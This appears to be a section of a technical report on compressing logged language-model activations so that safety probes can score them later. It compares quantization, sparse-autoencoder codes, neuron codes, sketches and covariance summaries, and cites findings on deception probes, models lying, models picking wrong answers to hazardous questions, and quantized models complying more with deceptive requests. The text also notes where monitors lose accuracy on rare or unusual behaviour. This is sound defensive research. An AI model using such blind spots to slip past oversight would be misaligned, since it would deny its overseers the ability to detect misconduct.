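*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the discovery of outlier coordinates to 2021, when Timkey and van Schijndel found a few dimensions with extremely large values in GPT-2. In 2022, Dettmers and colleagues published LLM.int8(), a method for running models with 8-bit arithmetic that keeps outlier coordinates in 16 bits and rounds the rest to 8. In 2024, Sun and colleagues described massive activations, which are rarer and more extreme. They count an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is more than 1,000 times the median for the same token.

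The two kinds of outlier need different remedies. An outlier feature recurs in the same coordinate for many tokens, so it can be handled by giving that coordinate its own scale. A massive activation affects few tokens, and its value hardly depends on the text. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), massive activations appear only in intermediate layers and in a few coordinates, which spike together. Developers often place probes in these layers.

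In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran the same 5,000 texts through 24 recent models from eight families. Twenty of the models met Sun's criterion. In 22 of the 24, the largest value was in the residual stream, which most probes read. The table gives figures for five of the models, including the step size that a single 8-bit scale would need for each.

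| Model | Largest value | Median size in the same token | 8-bit step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 167 | 0.23 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.58 | 12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | 277 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.9 | 337 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 | 31.2 | 5,461 |

In all five, a coordinate of median size would round to zero. Rotation would not be enough for Gemma 3, even at 8 bits. It would spread a value of 696,320 across an activation of about 5,000 numbers, leaving a typical rounding error of about 90, nearly three times the median size.

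Model size poorly predicts outlier size. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, has a peak 23 times lower than Qwen3-32B, a model of similar size without this routing. Results may also depend on which tokens a study includes. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports a peak of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, as do Chen and colleagues, but maximum values of only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Delisle and Tan's result for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B suggests that measurements that exclude first tokens could easily miss a much larger peak.

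A developer can measure a particular model's outliers with little compute. When Chen and colleagues repeated their scan on random subsets of 1,000 texts, the peaks varied by at most about 10%.

### Choosing which numbers share a scale

The coarsest option is one fixed scale for all tokens, set from the largest value in a calibration sample. A single massive activation in the sample leaves every token with poor resolution. Giving each token its own scale adds 2 bytes per token and limits this problem to the few tokens with massive activations.

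Using a separate scale for each coordinate adds no storage per token, because the whole log shares one list of scales. The variance of the score's error is then the sum of wᵢ²sᵢ²/12, where wᵢ is the probe's weight on coordinate i and sᵢ is that coordinate's step. A coordinate with a huge range gets a coarse step, but this matters only if the probe gives it a large weight. However, a fixed range clips any later value outside it, and a rare kind of misconduct might produce such values.

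Grouping limits an outlier's damage to its own group but requires storing more scales. If every 128 coordinates of a token share a 16-bit scale, the scales add an eighth of a bit per coordinate. In the example with one coordinate of 1,000, the outlier erases the other 127 coordinates in its group but doesn't affect the remaining 3,968.

Floating-point formats instead avoid the problem with steps that grow with the size of the number. An 8-bit format with three fraction bits represents values between 1 and 2 in steps of 1/8, and values between 512 and 1,024 in steps of 64. Without any rotation, the error for a coordinate just above 1 is about 0.04, compared with 0.14 for rotation and uniform rounding at the same number of bits. Only the outlier has a large error, about 18. At 4 bits, a floating-point format has too few values to do this well.

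### Rotation before rounding

Rotation-based methods became popular for running models with 4-bit arithmetic. QuaRot (Ashkboos et al., 2024) builds a rotation into the model's weights, which rotates the residual stream but leaves the model's output unchanged before rounding. A developer who logs activations from such a model gets Πx instead of x, and has to rotate any probe trained on the original model.

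*TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to single vectors and proves how much error it leaves. The method stores the vector's length, scales the vector to length 1 and rotates it. In d dimensions, each coordinate then follows a bell curve almost exactly, with variance 1/d, whatever the original vector was. The best rounding values for a bell curve are known in advance, so the method needs no training data. At 1 bit they are ±0.798/√d, and at 2 bits they are ±0.453/√d and ±1.51/√d. The values are closer together near zero, where most coordinates fall.

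The squared error, as a share of the vector's squared length, is about 0.36, 0.117, 0.03 and 0.009 at 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits. Each added bit cuts the squared error to roughly a quarter and so halves the typical error, whereas halving the error of a random projection takes four times as many numbers. Zandieh and colleagues also prove that for some vectors no method using b bits can get below 1/4ᵇ, so their method's squared error is within a factor of about 2.7 of the best possible.

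The table applies these results to the 8,192-number activations from the random projection example, with an original separation of 6. In the second case, 100 directions hold 95% of the variance and the signal lies in one of the others. The figures are theoretical and assume that scores are normally distributed and that the mean is subtracted from activations before they are logged.

| Bits per coordinate | Bytes per token | Separation, equal noise | Separation, quiet direction | Recall at 0.1% FPR, quiet direction |
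|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 8% |
| 2 | 2,048 | 5.6 | 3.1 | 52% |
| 3 | 3,072 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 93% |
| 4 | 4,096 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 99% |

A signal in a high-variance direction keeps a separation of nearly 6 at 1 bit. A signal in a low-variance direction loses more separation because rounding after rotation adds the same amount of noise in every direction, and that amount depends on the activation's norm.

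Rounding still does far better than projection at the same size. Storing 512 random projections at 16 bits also takes 1,024 bytes, and a frozen probe applied to them had separations of 1.46 under equal noise and 0.34 in the quiet direction.

Quantization, unlike random projection, requires the system to subtract the average activation before it writes the log. Rounding is not linear, so a large average causes a loss of precision that later subtraction cannot undo. For the same reason, it helps to store the loud directions at higher precision, as with the outlier. Storing the 100 loud coordinates at 16 bits each (200 bytes in total) and the rest at 1 bit each raises the separation in the quiet direction from 1.7 to 4.8.

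A budget of 256 bytes allows only a quarter of a bit per coordinate, so projection has to reduce the number of coordinates before quantization. Under equal noise, 2,048 projected coordinates at 1 bit each give a separation of 2.4, compared with 1.5 for 512 coordinates at 4 bits each.

The published tests of TurboQuant cover two tasks, neither of which involves a probe. The first is compressing the key–value cache, the memory of earlier tokens that a model uses while generating text. Zandieh and colleagues found no loss in quality at 3.5 bits per number and a slight loss at 2.5. The second is vector search, which finds the stored vectors most similar to a query. Both tasks depend on inner products, as a linear probe does.

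### The one-bit correction

Rounding values chosen to minimize squared error make inner products too small on average. With 1 bit per coordinate, the expected result is 2/π, or 64%, of the true value. TurboQuant therefore has a second version that spends one bit fewer on ordinary rounding and uses the saved bit to correct the bias. It computes the residual r, the difference between the vector and its rounded version, multiplies r by a random matrix S and stores only the signs of the result, together with the length of r. The estimate of w·r is

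(√(π/2)/d) |r| (Sw)·sign(Sr),

which is correct on average. Adding it to the score of the rounded vector removes the bias.

A probe works better without the correction. A bias that multiplies every w·x by the same known factor doesn't change the ranking of the texts, and the analyst can undo it by dividing by that factor. The correction removes this bias but adds random error. For vectors of length 1 at 2 bits, the error variance is 0.56/d with the correction, compared with about 0.13/d from simply rescaling the ordinary rounded vector. In the quiet direction of the example, the correction would reduce the separation from 3.1 to 1.7.

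Ben-Basat, Ben-Itzhak and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in experiments reported in *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work*. Several of them developed EDEN, a 2022 method that also rotates and rounds but computes a separate rescaling factor for each vector. EDEN's unbiased version was more accurate at 2 bits than TurboQuant's corrected version at 3 bits. Ben-Basat and colleagues have an interest in the comparison because they argue that TurboQuant's basic version is a special case of their own method, but the formulas support that claim.

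Engineers compressing key–value caches have dropped the correction too. *OScaR* (2026) reports that a widely used open-source implementation leaves it out because attention's softmax amplifies the added variance and makes the generated text worse. A linear probe has no softmax, but probes with attention pooling do, so the added variance could harm them in the same way.

### Storing only signs

RaBitQ, a vector-search method that predates TurboQuant, estimates inner products from little more than one bit per coordinate. It subtracts a reference vector, such as the average, scales the result to a vector o of length 1, rotates it and keeps only the signs. Each sign stands for +1/√d or −1/√d, so together they define a second vector of length 1, ō. *SAQ* (2025) notes that ō·o is almost always close to 0.8. RaBitQ stores the exact value of ō·o and estimates o·w as (ō·w)/(ō·o), which is correct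 on average.

The record stores one bit for each of the d coordinates plus two numbers, which takes about 1,032 bytes when d is 8,192. If the centered activation has length 30 and w has length 1, the typical error in the score is 0.25. A random projection to 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each takes about twice as much space and has a typical error of 0.94.

Centering and rotation are both necessary. In the activation with one coordinate of 1,000 and 4,095 coordinates near 1, every sign is positive before these steps, so the signs can't be used to tell one text from another.

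Later versions of RaBitQ use several bits (b) per coordinate. *RaanA* (2025), which applies the method to model weights, gives the estimate as t(x̄ − c)·Pw. Here x̄ is the list of stored whole numbers, t is a stored scale, P is the rotation, and c = (2ᵇ − 1)/2 centers the stored values on zero. An analyst can compute Pw once and then score the whole log without decompressing it.

RaBitQ also provides an error bar for each estimate. *RaBitQ-SSD* (2026) describes search systems that use these error bars to rule out most candidates before examining the rest at higher precision. A developer could do the same with logged activations, accepting the monitor's result when the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold and rerunning the text through the model when it doesn't.

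### Product quantization

Product quantization fits its rounding values to data. The developer splits each activation into blocks, for example 1,024 blocks of 8 coordinates, and runs a clustering algorithm to find 256 typical patterns for each block. The log stores only the number of the pattern nearest to each block, which takes one byte, or 1 bit per coordinate. To apply a linear probe, the analyst computes a table of every pattern's score in advance, then adds up 1,024 entries for each token.

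This works well when coordinates within a block vary together. Like principal component analysis, it can miss rare behavior, because the clustering puts its patterns where ordinary traffic is dense. Two activations may get the same byte if they differ only in a way that was rare in the sample.

The better quantization method for vector search depends on the number of dimensions. *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026) compared product quantization with RaBitQ at about the same size. At the lowest bit rate, product quantization was 29.5 points more accurate with 128 dimensions and 1.9 points more accurate with 768, but 2.3 points less accurate with 1,024. Training product quantization took 493 of the 634 seconds needed to build one index, while RaBitQ needs no training. If the trend continues, RaBitQ would be more accurate for activations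 with thousands of coordinates, though their structure differs from that of search embeddings.

### Rounding the served model's weights

The quantization discussed so far applies only to logged activations, which are rounded after the model has used them, so it can't change the model's behavior. To save memory, developers also round the weights of the models they serve, which can change both the models' behavior and their activations. Papers often call both kinds of rounding "4-bit" or "8-bit" quantization, but results for one are weak evidence about the other.

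No published study appears to have compared a safety probe's performance on logged activations before and after rounding. The case for rounding logged activations rests on theory and on results from vector search and cache compression.

There is more evidence on quantizing weights. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) found that Qwen3-4B went along with 42.7% of deceptive requests before its weights were rounded to 4 bits and 53.7% after. With 300 prompts per test, the sampling error of that difference is about 4 points, so the rise is probably real, but a rise of 4.3 points at 8 bits could be chance. The model still followed ordinary explicit instructions about as well as before.

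General quality scores can therefore miss such changes. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) examined 51 combinations of model and quantization method and found that stable quality did not reliably indicate stable safety. For image classifiers, *Recti-Q* (Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin, 2026) found that rounding weights to 4 bits reduced accuracy by at most about one percentage point on clean images, but by up to 5.6 points on corrupted ones. A monitor that still performs well on ordinary traffic after such rounding may have lost more accuracy on unusual inputs.

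### Old probes on newly quantized models

A developer may train a probe on a model and later serve a quantized version of that model. The probe then receives activations affected by accumulated rounding in all earlier layers.

Duan's study of model updates, which found frozen probes fragile under fine-tuning, also covers quantization. It used linear probes on six layers of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse.

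| Change to the model | Median change in AUROC | Share of cases with a drop of at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 8 or 4 bits, simple formats | −0.002 | 1.5% |
| Weights rounded with calibration data (GPTQ, AWQ) | −0.006 | 3.3% |
| Weights and activations at 8 bits | −0.006 | 0.8% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% |
| LoRA on a model with 4-bit weights | −0.057 | 53.8% |

No probe fell below an AUROC of 0.7 in any of the 840 cases with quantization alone. Only Qwen2.5-7B was tested with the calibrated and 8-bit activation methods. Duan also measured recall at a 1% false positive rate, but summarized it by probe type across all updates, including fine-tuning. Across those updates, the high-stakes probes lost a median of 12 points of recall, while their AUROC fell by only 0.014.

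*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* presents a possible way to keep probes from going stale under quantization. Its probes take as input each activation's similarity to a set of reference activations, rather than the activation itself. Probes that used one common reference set lost at most 0.4 points on average under quantization, and none fell far enough to count as stale.

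### Why 8-bit activations can do more harm than 4-bit weights

*The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues, 2026), a study of search systems, reports much more alarming results than Duan's. It counts how often rounding changed a model's top result, either the category it assigned to an input or the item it ranked first in a search.

| Rounding | Classifications changed | Top search results changed |
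|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| 4-bit weights | 4.5% | 29.8% |
| 8-bit weights and 8-bit activations | 6.5% | 52.6% |
| 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations | 8.7% | 60.1% |

Zhou and colleagues found that rounding activations to 8 bits did more damage than rounding weights to 4. They gave each activation tensor one fixed scale, set by the largest value in a calibration sample, which is the arrangement most vulnerable to outliers. They did not test a separate scale for each token. Their models also rounded the input of every linear layer, so errors built up from layer to layer, whereas logging rounds each activation only once. The result is a reason to choose the scale carefully, but it does not show that 8 bits are too few for a log.

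The difference between the two columns matters more for monitoring. If rounding changes every score by at most ε, it can't move the top choice below the runner-up when the gap between them is at least 2ε. Training a classifier pushes the correct category's score well above the others, but nothing similar widens the gap between the top two search results. In one comparison, Zhou and colleagues used the same embeddings from a model with 4-bit weights for both tasks. A linear probe changed its answer for 8.6% of inputs, while a nearest-neighbor search changed its top result for 41.2%.

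A monitoring probe resembles the classifier, since rounding changes its decision only for texts that score close to the threshold. Searching a log for activations similar to those of a known incident is retrieval, which may need more bits per coordinate than a probe, or a second pass in which the analyst replays the closest matches and reranks them at full precision.

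## Sketches, compressed sensing and sparse features

If an activation is the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, it can be described much more briefly than by listing its thousands of coordinates. With compressed sensing, the logging system stores random measurements of the activation, and an analyst later works out which directions were present. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the logging system finds the directions first and stores a short list of them. Both methods depend on how well a few dictionary directions can describe a real activation.

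### Recovering a sparse vector from a few measurements

Suppose x = Da, where the m columns of D are the dictionary's directions and a is a list of m strengths, only s of them nonzero. The log stores k random measurements, Rx, as in random projection. An analyst who knows D can recover a if k is at least a constant times s·ln(m/s). With s = 64 and m = 65,536, s·ln(m/s) is 64 × ln(1,024), or about 444. In the ideal case, where RD behaves like a matrix of independent random numbers, the constant for the standard recovery method is about 2, so the log needs 900 to 1,000 numbers per token.

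An example with three dictionary items and two measurements shows how recovery works and how it fails. Let the columns of RD be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the log contains (−1, 1.73), only the second item fits on its own, with strength 2. But if the first two items are both present with strength 1, the log contains (0.5, 0.87), which also fits the third item alone with strength −1. An analyst who prefers the explanation with the fewest items would choose the wrong one. Checking every combination of 65,536 items is impossible, so the standard method picks the strengths that fit the measurements and have the smallest sum of absolute values.

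Sparse features can be recovered reliably if RD has the restricted isometry property. *Learning Hierarchical Sparse Representations using Iterative Dictionary Learning and Dimension Reduction* (2011) defines a matrix with this property as one that changes the squared length of every s-sparse vector by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. The difference between two s-sparse vectors has at most 2s non-zero entries, so a matrix with this property for 2s keeps every pair of distinct s-sparse vectors apart.

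The property fails if two dictionary directions are nearly parallel, because the measurements hardly distinguish them. A worst-case condition guarantees recovery when s, the number of active items, is below (1 + 1/μ)/2, where μ is the largest cosine between any two directions. For 65,536 random directions in 8,192 dimensions, μ is about 0.07, so the condition covers only seven active items. Even the best possible dictionary of that size would raise the guarantee to only 48. Recovery usually works with far more active items than the condition covers, but learned dictionaries are less evenly spread than random ones. For example, *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) mentions SAEs that learn dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts.

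Real activations also have a remainder, e, that the dictionary doesn't explain, and the recovery error grows in proportion to its length. Suppose 64 nearly perpendicular items each have strength 1, the remainder holds 7% of the activation's squared length, and a probe reads one of the items. A frozen probe applied directly to 1,024 random projections has a typical error of 0.26. An ideal decoder that knew which 64 items were present would reduce this to about 0.07. A real decoder has to find the items by solving an optimization problem for every token, which is practical for a few suspicious texts but not for a trillion tokens.

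### Classifying without recovery

A classifier can work directly on the measurements, without recovering the original vector. In *Compressed Learning* (2009), Calderbank, Jafarpour and Schapire proved that a support vector machine, a common kind of linear classifier, does nearly as well on the measurements of sparse data as the best linear classifier does on the data itself. Its weight vector is a weighted sum of training examples, so its scores depend only on inner products between pairs of sparse vectors. A measurement matrix with the restricted isometry property nearly preserves those inner products. The bound on the loss in performance grows with the norm of the best classifier's weight vector, so the guarantee is weak for a probe that needs large weights to pick up a small signal.

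The logging system doesn't need the dictionary, so a developer can train a better one after writing the log. However, the log is the same as in random projection, and the theorem doesn't improve the separations calculated for it or allow a smaller k. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma needs k to grow with the logarithm of the number of stored vectors, which is 27.6 for a trillion tokens. The corresponding number here is 444, but the guarantee covers every possible sparse vector and allows recovery.

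### How sparse real activations are

Researchers test the sparsity assumption by training SAEs. An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation into feature strengths f, and a decoder, which turns them back into an approximate activation x̂. In the notation of *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025),

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce |x − x̂|² while keeping most entries of f at zero. A TopK SAE enforces this sparsity directly, using a σ that keeps only the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

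Ayonrinde and colleagues describe an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 that explains 93% of the variance with about 65 of its 25,000 features active at a time. In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung (2026) trained a smaller SAE on layer 6 that explained 86% with 32 of its 12,288 features active. Real activations are therefore only approximately sparse. The 7% of variance that the first SAE leaves unexplained corresponds to an error 26% as long as a typical centered activation. In a model with massive activations, a single direction may hold almost all of the variance, so explained variance can also overstate how well an SAE reconstructs activations.

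Some SAE features are not sparse. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* studies those that are active on more than 10% of tokens. SAE training also doesn't produce a unique dictionary. When Yeung retrained the same SAE on the same data with a different random seed, only 23% of the original features reappeared, counting two features as the same if their activation strengths correlated above 0.9. Training ten times as long raised this to 42%. Compressed sensing assumes that a fixed dictionary generated the data, and these results give little reason to think that SAE training finds one.

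### Storing an SAE code

An SAE record lists the active features and their strengths. With 65,536 features, each index takes 16 bits, and an 8-bit strength makes 24. A record of 64 features therefore takes 192 bytes, about 1/85 the size of an uncompressed activation of 8,192 16-bit numbers. Because the order of the list doesn't matter, an encoder can save another 37 bytes. For s active features out of m, Ayonrinde and colleagues give the general bound as s(B + log₂ m) bits, where B is the number of bits used for each strength. For GPT-2 this comes to 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 for the dense activation at the same precision. Keeping more features takes more bytes but reduces the error. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) treats this tradeoff as a case of Shannon's rate-distortion theory.

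Encoding an activation takes about 1.1 billion operations. This is 128 times as many as projecting it to 512 numbers, but only 0.5% of what a model with 100 billion active parameters uses per token. The encoder and decoder together take up about 2.1 gigabytes, and the developer has to keep the decoder for as long as it keeps the log.

To apply a frozen linear probe, an analyst first computes the probe's weight on each feature, which is w·dᵢ for a feature with direction dᵢ. If a record lists feature 7 at strength 3 and feature 90 at strength 2, and the probe's weights on them are 0.5 and −1, the score is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 plus a constant. The list also works as a search index, so an investigator can find every token on which feature 90 was active without running a probe.

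The error in the score is w·(x − x̂), which probably won't average out the way rounding error does. If the dictionary has no feature for a rare behavior, the code omits that behavior every time. In the earlier example with 100 loud directions, the quiet directions together held 5% of the variance, so an SAE that explains 93% of the variance could miss all of them.

Storing rounded activations and applying the SAE later avoids committing to one dictionary. Yeung ran compressed GPT-2 activations through an existing SAE and checked whether each feature still correlated above 0.9 with its original values. At 6 bits per number, or 4 bits with 16 outlier coordinates kept at higher precision, 99.9% of features met that threshold. Training a new SAE on the compressed activations is much harder, as the table shows.

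| Data for the new SAE | Original features that reappeared |
|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 60.6% |
| 4 bits, each coordinate standardized first | 38.0% |
| Uncompressed, different random seed | 23.0% |
| 4 bits, one scale per token | 15.6% |
| PCA | 7.8% |
| Random projection | 2.8% |

These percentages exaggerate the damage from mild compression. Altering one value in a million by the smallest possible amount reduced the share of features that reappeared to 70.5%, so Yeung recommends comparing each method with the result for a different seed. PCA and random projection clearly fail by that standard. Reconstruction error would not have revealed the difference between the better methods. Unexplained variance was 13.55% at 16 bits and 13.61% at 4 bits with outliers kept, while the share of features that reappeared fell from 60.6% to 37.6%.

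Yeung also tested linear probes on the compressed activations, and mostly the same methods passed and failed as before. One exception was PCA with 256 components, which preserved the probe's accuracy on one of two tasks. Evidently, a compressed log can work for some probes and still be useless for learning new features.

### Probes on SAE features

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of SAE probes with ordinary ones, covering 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on a front page. The probes used the last token's activation in Gemma-2-9B. SAE probes read up to 128 features, chosen because their averages differed most between the two classes. For each task, the researchers selected the probe that did best on validation data, first from five ordinary methods and then from those five plus SAE probes.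 With SAE probes included, they selected one for 14 tasks, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no average improvement when training data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabeled.

These experiments tested whether SAEs add anything to probes on full activations, so they don't measure what a log would lose. But SAE probes did better when the SAE had more active features per token and when the probe used more features, which suggests that very short records reduce accuracy.

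SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones when the test data differed from the training data. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in test sentences that were in a different language from the training sentences. The eight features that best separated the training classes included one for objects and materials in scientific experiments. A probe using only the most relevant feature, which responds to mentions of living rooms, had an AUROC 0.024 higher on the test sentences than a probe using all eight.

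Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, report better results from OpenAI. Their SAE for GPT-4o had about 512,000 features, with 64 active per token, so storing a token's active features with 8-bit strengths would take 216 bytes. They tested it on harassment, violence, incorrect answers and movie-review sentiment. Probes on each SAE feature's maximum over a text generally did better than probes on the last token's full activation. For harassment, ten features were enough for a competitive probe when training data was plentiful.

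Pooling explains much of the advantage, because the SAE probe could use every token and the ordinary probe used only the last one. Taking the maximum of each coordinate across tokens did not help with full activations, presumably because a single coordinate has no consistent meaning. On sentiment, where the last token probably contains most of the signal, the max-pooled SAE probe did worse than the ordinary one when training data was limited. SAE probes also generalized worse in two of four tests on new kinds of data, most clearly when Tillman and Mossing trained them on English and tested them on other languages.

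A log for max-pooled probes can be very small because it needs only each feature's highest strength in a text. If 5,000 different features appear in a 1,000-token text, their indexes and highest strengths take 15 kilobytes, or 15 bytes per token.

Tillman and Mossing also tried the encoder's values from before it sets the small ones to zero, since that step destroys some information. On the last token, a sentiment probe using these values was competitive with one on the full activation. They don't reduce storage, though, because there are 512,000 of them per token.

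*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) provides the most direct comparison for deception. They trained the same types of probe on full activations from layer 31 of Gemma-2-27B and on the corresponding features of a 131,072-feature SAE. The test sets came from Liars' Bench, a set of situations in which models lie. The table compares logistic regression probes trained on a separate set of lies with probes trained on half of each test set.

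| AUROC | Separate training set: activations | Separate training set: SAE | Same test set: activations | Same test set: SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model misstates what it is | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Model hides that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Model picks wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Model denies having hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

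The last two columns are more informative about compression, because three of the four probes with separate training data did no better than guessing even on full activations. For the probes trained on the test situations, using the SAE lowered scores by at most 0.03. However, those probes used activations from an added question asking whether the last response was deceptive, and ordinary traffic would not contain that question.

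With separate training data and a fixed threshold, recall fell from 0.93 to 0.86 on the first test, even though AUROC was equal, and from 0.32 to 0.13 on the last. Some of this drop may come from differently calibrated scores rather than lost information. Moustafa and colleagues did not report false positive rates or test for statistical significance, and they did not round the feature strengths as one would when logging them.

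In an earlier test, published on the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used SAE features to detect harmful prompts about biological weapons. They found that these features could compete with full activations, but advised that full activations may be preferable when performance matters most. Across these studies, a good SAE code seems to preserve most of the signal for common concepts, but it is weaker on traffic unlike the training data.

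### Neurons as a ready-made code

A model's own neurons could replace the learned dictionary. Each neuron, a hidden unit in a feed-forward block, adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's value. Storing the strongest neurons requires no extra training, and every analyst with the model uses the same index.

Researchers long avoided neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things, but several studies in 2026 challenged that view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main role when positive and negative values are counted separately, though the figure depends on how weak values are treated. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

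*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 200 neurons reproduced almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's behavior on a grammar task. This shows how many neurons matter for one narrow choice, not how many are needed to describe a token. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to storage. It found that setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron values in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero on every token raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

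A larger model can need a smaller share of its neurons but more neurons in total. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a study of 23 models with the same 2.9% limit, the share of neurons needed in the Gemma 3 family fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Storing these neurons' values for the largest model takes about 450 kilobytes per token, at one byte per value plus one bit for every neuron in the model to mark which are present. Storing its residual stream at all 62 layers takes less, about 330 kilobytes per token at 8 bits per number.

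A probe might need far fewer neurons than next-word prediction does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons as detectors of harmful text without labeled examples. These detectors generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than trained classifiers. A log of chosen neurons would be small, but someone would have to choose the neurons in advance, which is also the weakness of logging known probe scores. Neurons from one layer also can't reproduce the input of an ordinary probe, because they supply only part of the residual stream.

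### Count Sketch and feature hashing

*Finding Frequent Items in Data Streams* (Charikar, Chen and Farach-Colton, 2002) introduced Count Sketch, which compresses a vector by adding its coordinates in random groups. One hash function assigns each coordinate to one of k buckets, a second gives it a plus or minus sign, and each bucket stores the sum of its signed coordinates. To estimate a coordinate, the analyst multiplies its bucket's value by its sign.

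A sketch of x = (0, 5, 0, 0, 3, 0) might use three buckets, which hold coordinates 1 and 4, 2 and 6, and 3 and 5. If coordinates 4 and 5 are multiplied by −1 before each bucket is summed, the sketch is (0, 5, −3). Reversing the signs gives the correct values of 5 and 3 for coordinates 2 and 5, but it gives 5 instead of 0 for coordinate 6, which shares a bucket with coordinate 2. Repeating the process with two more groupings and taking the median of the three estimates corrects this error.

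| Coordinate | True value | First grouping | Second grouping | Third grouping | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This example stores nine numbers to describe six, but the method saves space on long vectors. Each estimate is right on average and has a variance of at most |x|²/k. The chance that the median of the estimates is far off falls exponentially with the number of groupings.

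Feature hashing uses a single grouping to estimate inner products, which is what a linear probe needs. For w = (1, 1, 0, 0, 2, 1), the true score is 5 + 6 = 11. Hashing w in the same way as x gives (1, 2, −2), and the estimated score is 0 + 10 + 6 = 16. The error of 5 comes from coordinate 2's value meeting coordinate 6's weight in their shared bucket. Weinberger and colleagues, in *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning* (2009), derived the variance of this estimate, which equals

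(|w|²|x|² + (w·x)² − 2Σwᵢ²xᵢ²)/k.

Without the last term, this is the formula for a dense random projection, so for most probes hashing is about as accurate at the same size. Hashing needs only 8,192 additions per activation and, more usefully, a huge coordinate affects only its own bucket. With 512 buckets, the analyst can ignore that bucket and lose only about 16 of the 8,192 coordinates, whereas a dense projection spreads the huge coordinate over all 512 stored numbers.

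Sketches are useful for totals over many tokens, because the sketch of a sum is the sum of the sketches. A single token's SAE code doesn't need one, since the exact list already fits in 192 bytes. For example, an operator might want to know which pairs of features an account activates together unusually often. There are 2.1 billion possible pairs, and exact counters for all of them would take 8.6 gigabytes. A sketch that groups the pairs in five different ways, with a million counters for each grouping, takes 20 megabytes. If an account's million tokens spread their pairs evenly, the typical error in a single estimate is about 60, so a pair that occurred 1,000 times would stand out. Real features are far from evenly spread, and common pairs would increase the error.

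### Summaries of a whole traffic stream

The smallest useful record of all describes the traffic as a whole. A running mean needs only one vector and a count, with the update

μₙ = μₙ₋₁ + (xₙ − μₙ₋₁)/n.

A running covariance matrix for activations of 8,192 numbers takes 134 megabytes at 4 bytes per entry, no matter how many tokens it covers. Saving a new matrix every hour uses 3.2 gigabytes a day, compared with 256 terabytes for the compressed log of a trillion tokens.

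With the mean μ and covariance Σ of the activations, an analyst can compute any linear probe's average score w·μ + b and score variance wᵀΣw over all traffic, even if the probe was built later. If either value changes from one week to the next, the traffic has shifted in a way the probe can detect. The covariance also helps to train new probes. If the two class means in a labeled dataset differ by Δ, the best linear weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹Δ, and live traffic provides a realistic estimate of Σ.

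Separate covariance matrices for a million accounts would take 134 terabytes. Frequent Directions shrinks them by keeping ℓ rows of d numbers for each account and putting each new activation in an empty row. When the rows are full, it rotates them into perpendicular directions and subtracts the smallest squared length from every row's squared length, which empties at least one row. With ℓ = 64, each account's summary takes 2.1 megabytes.

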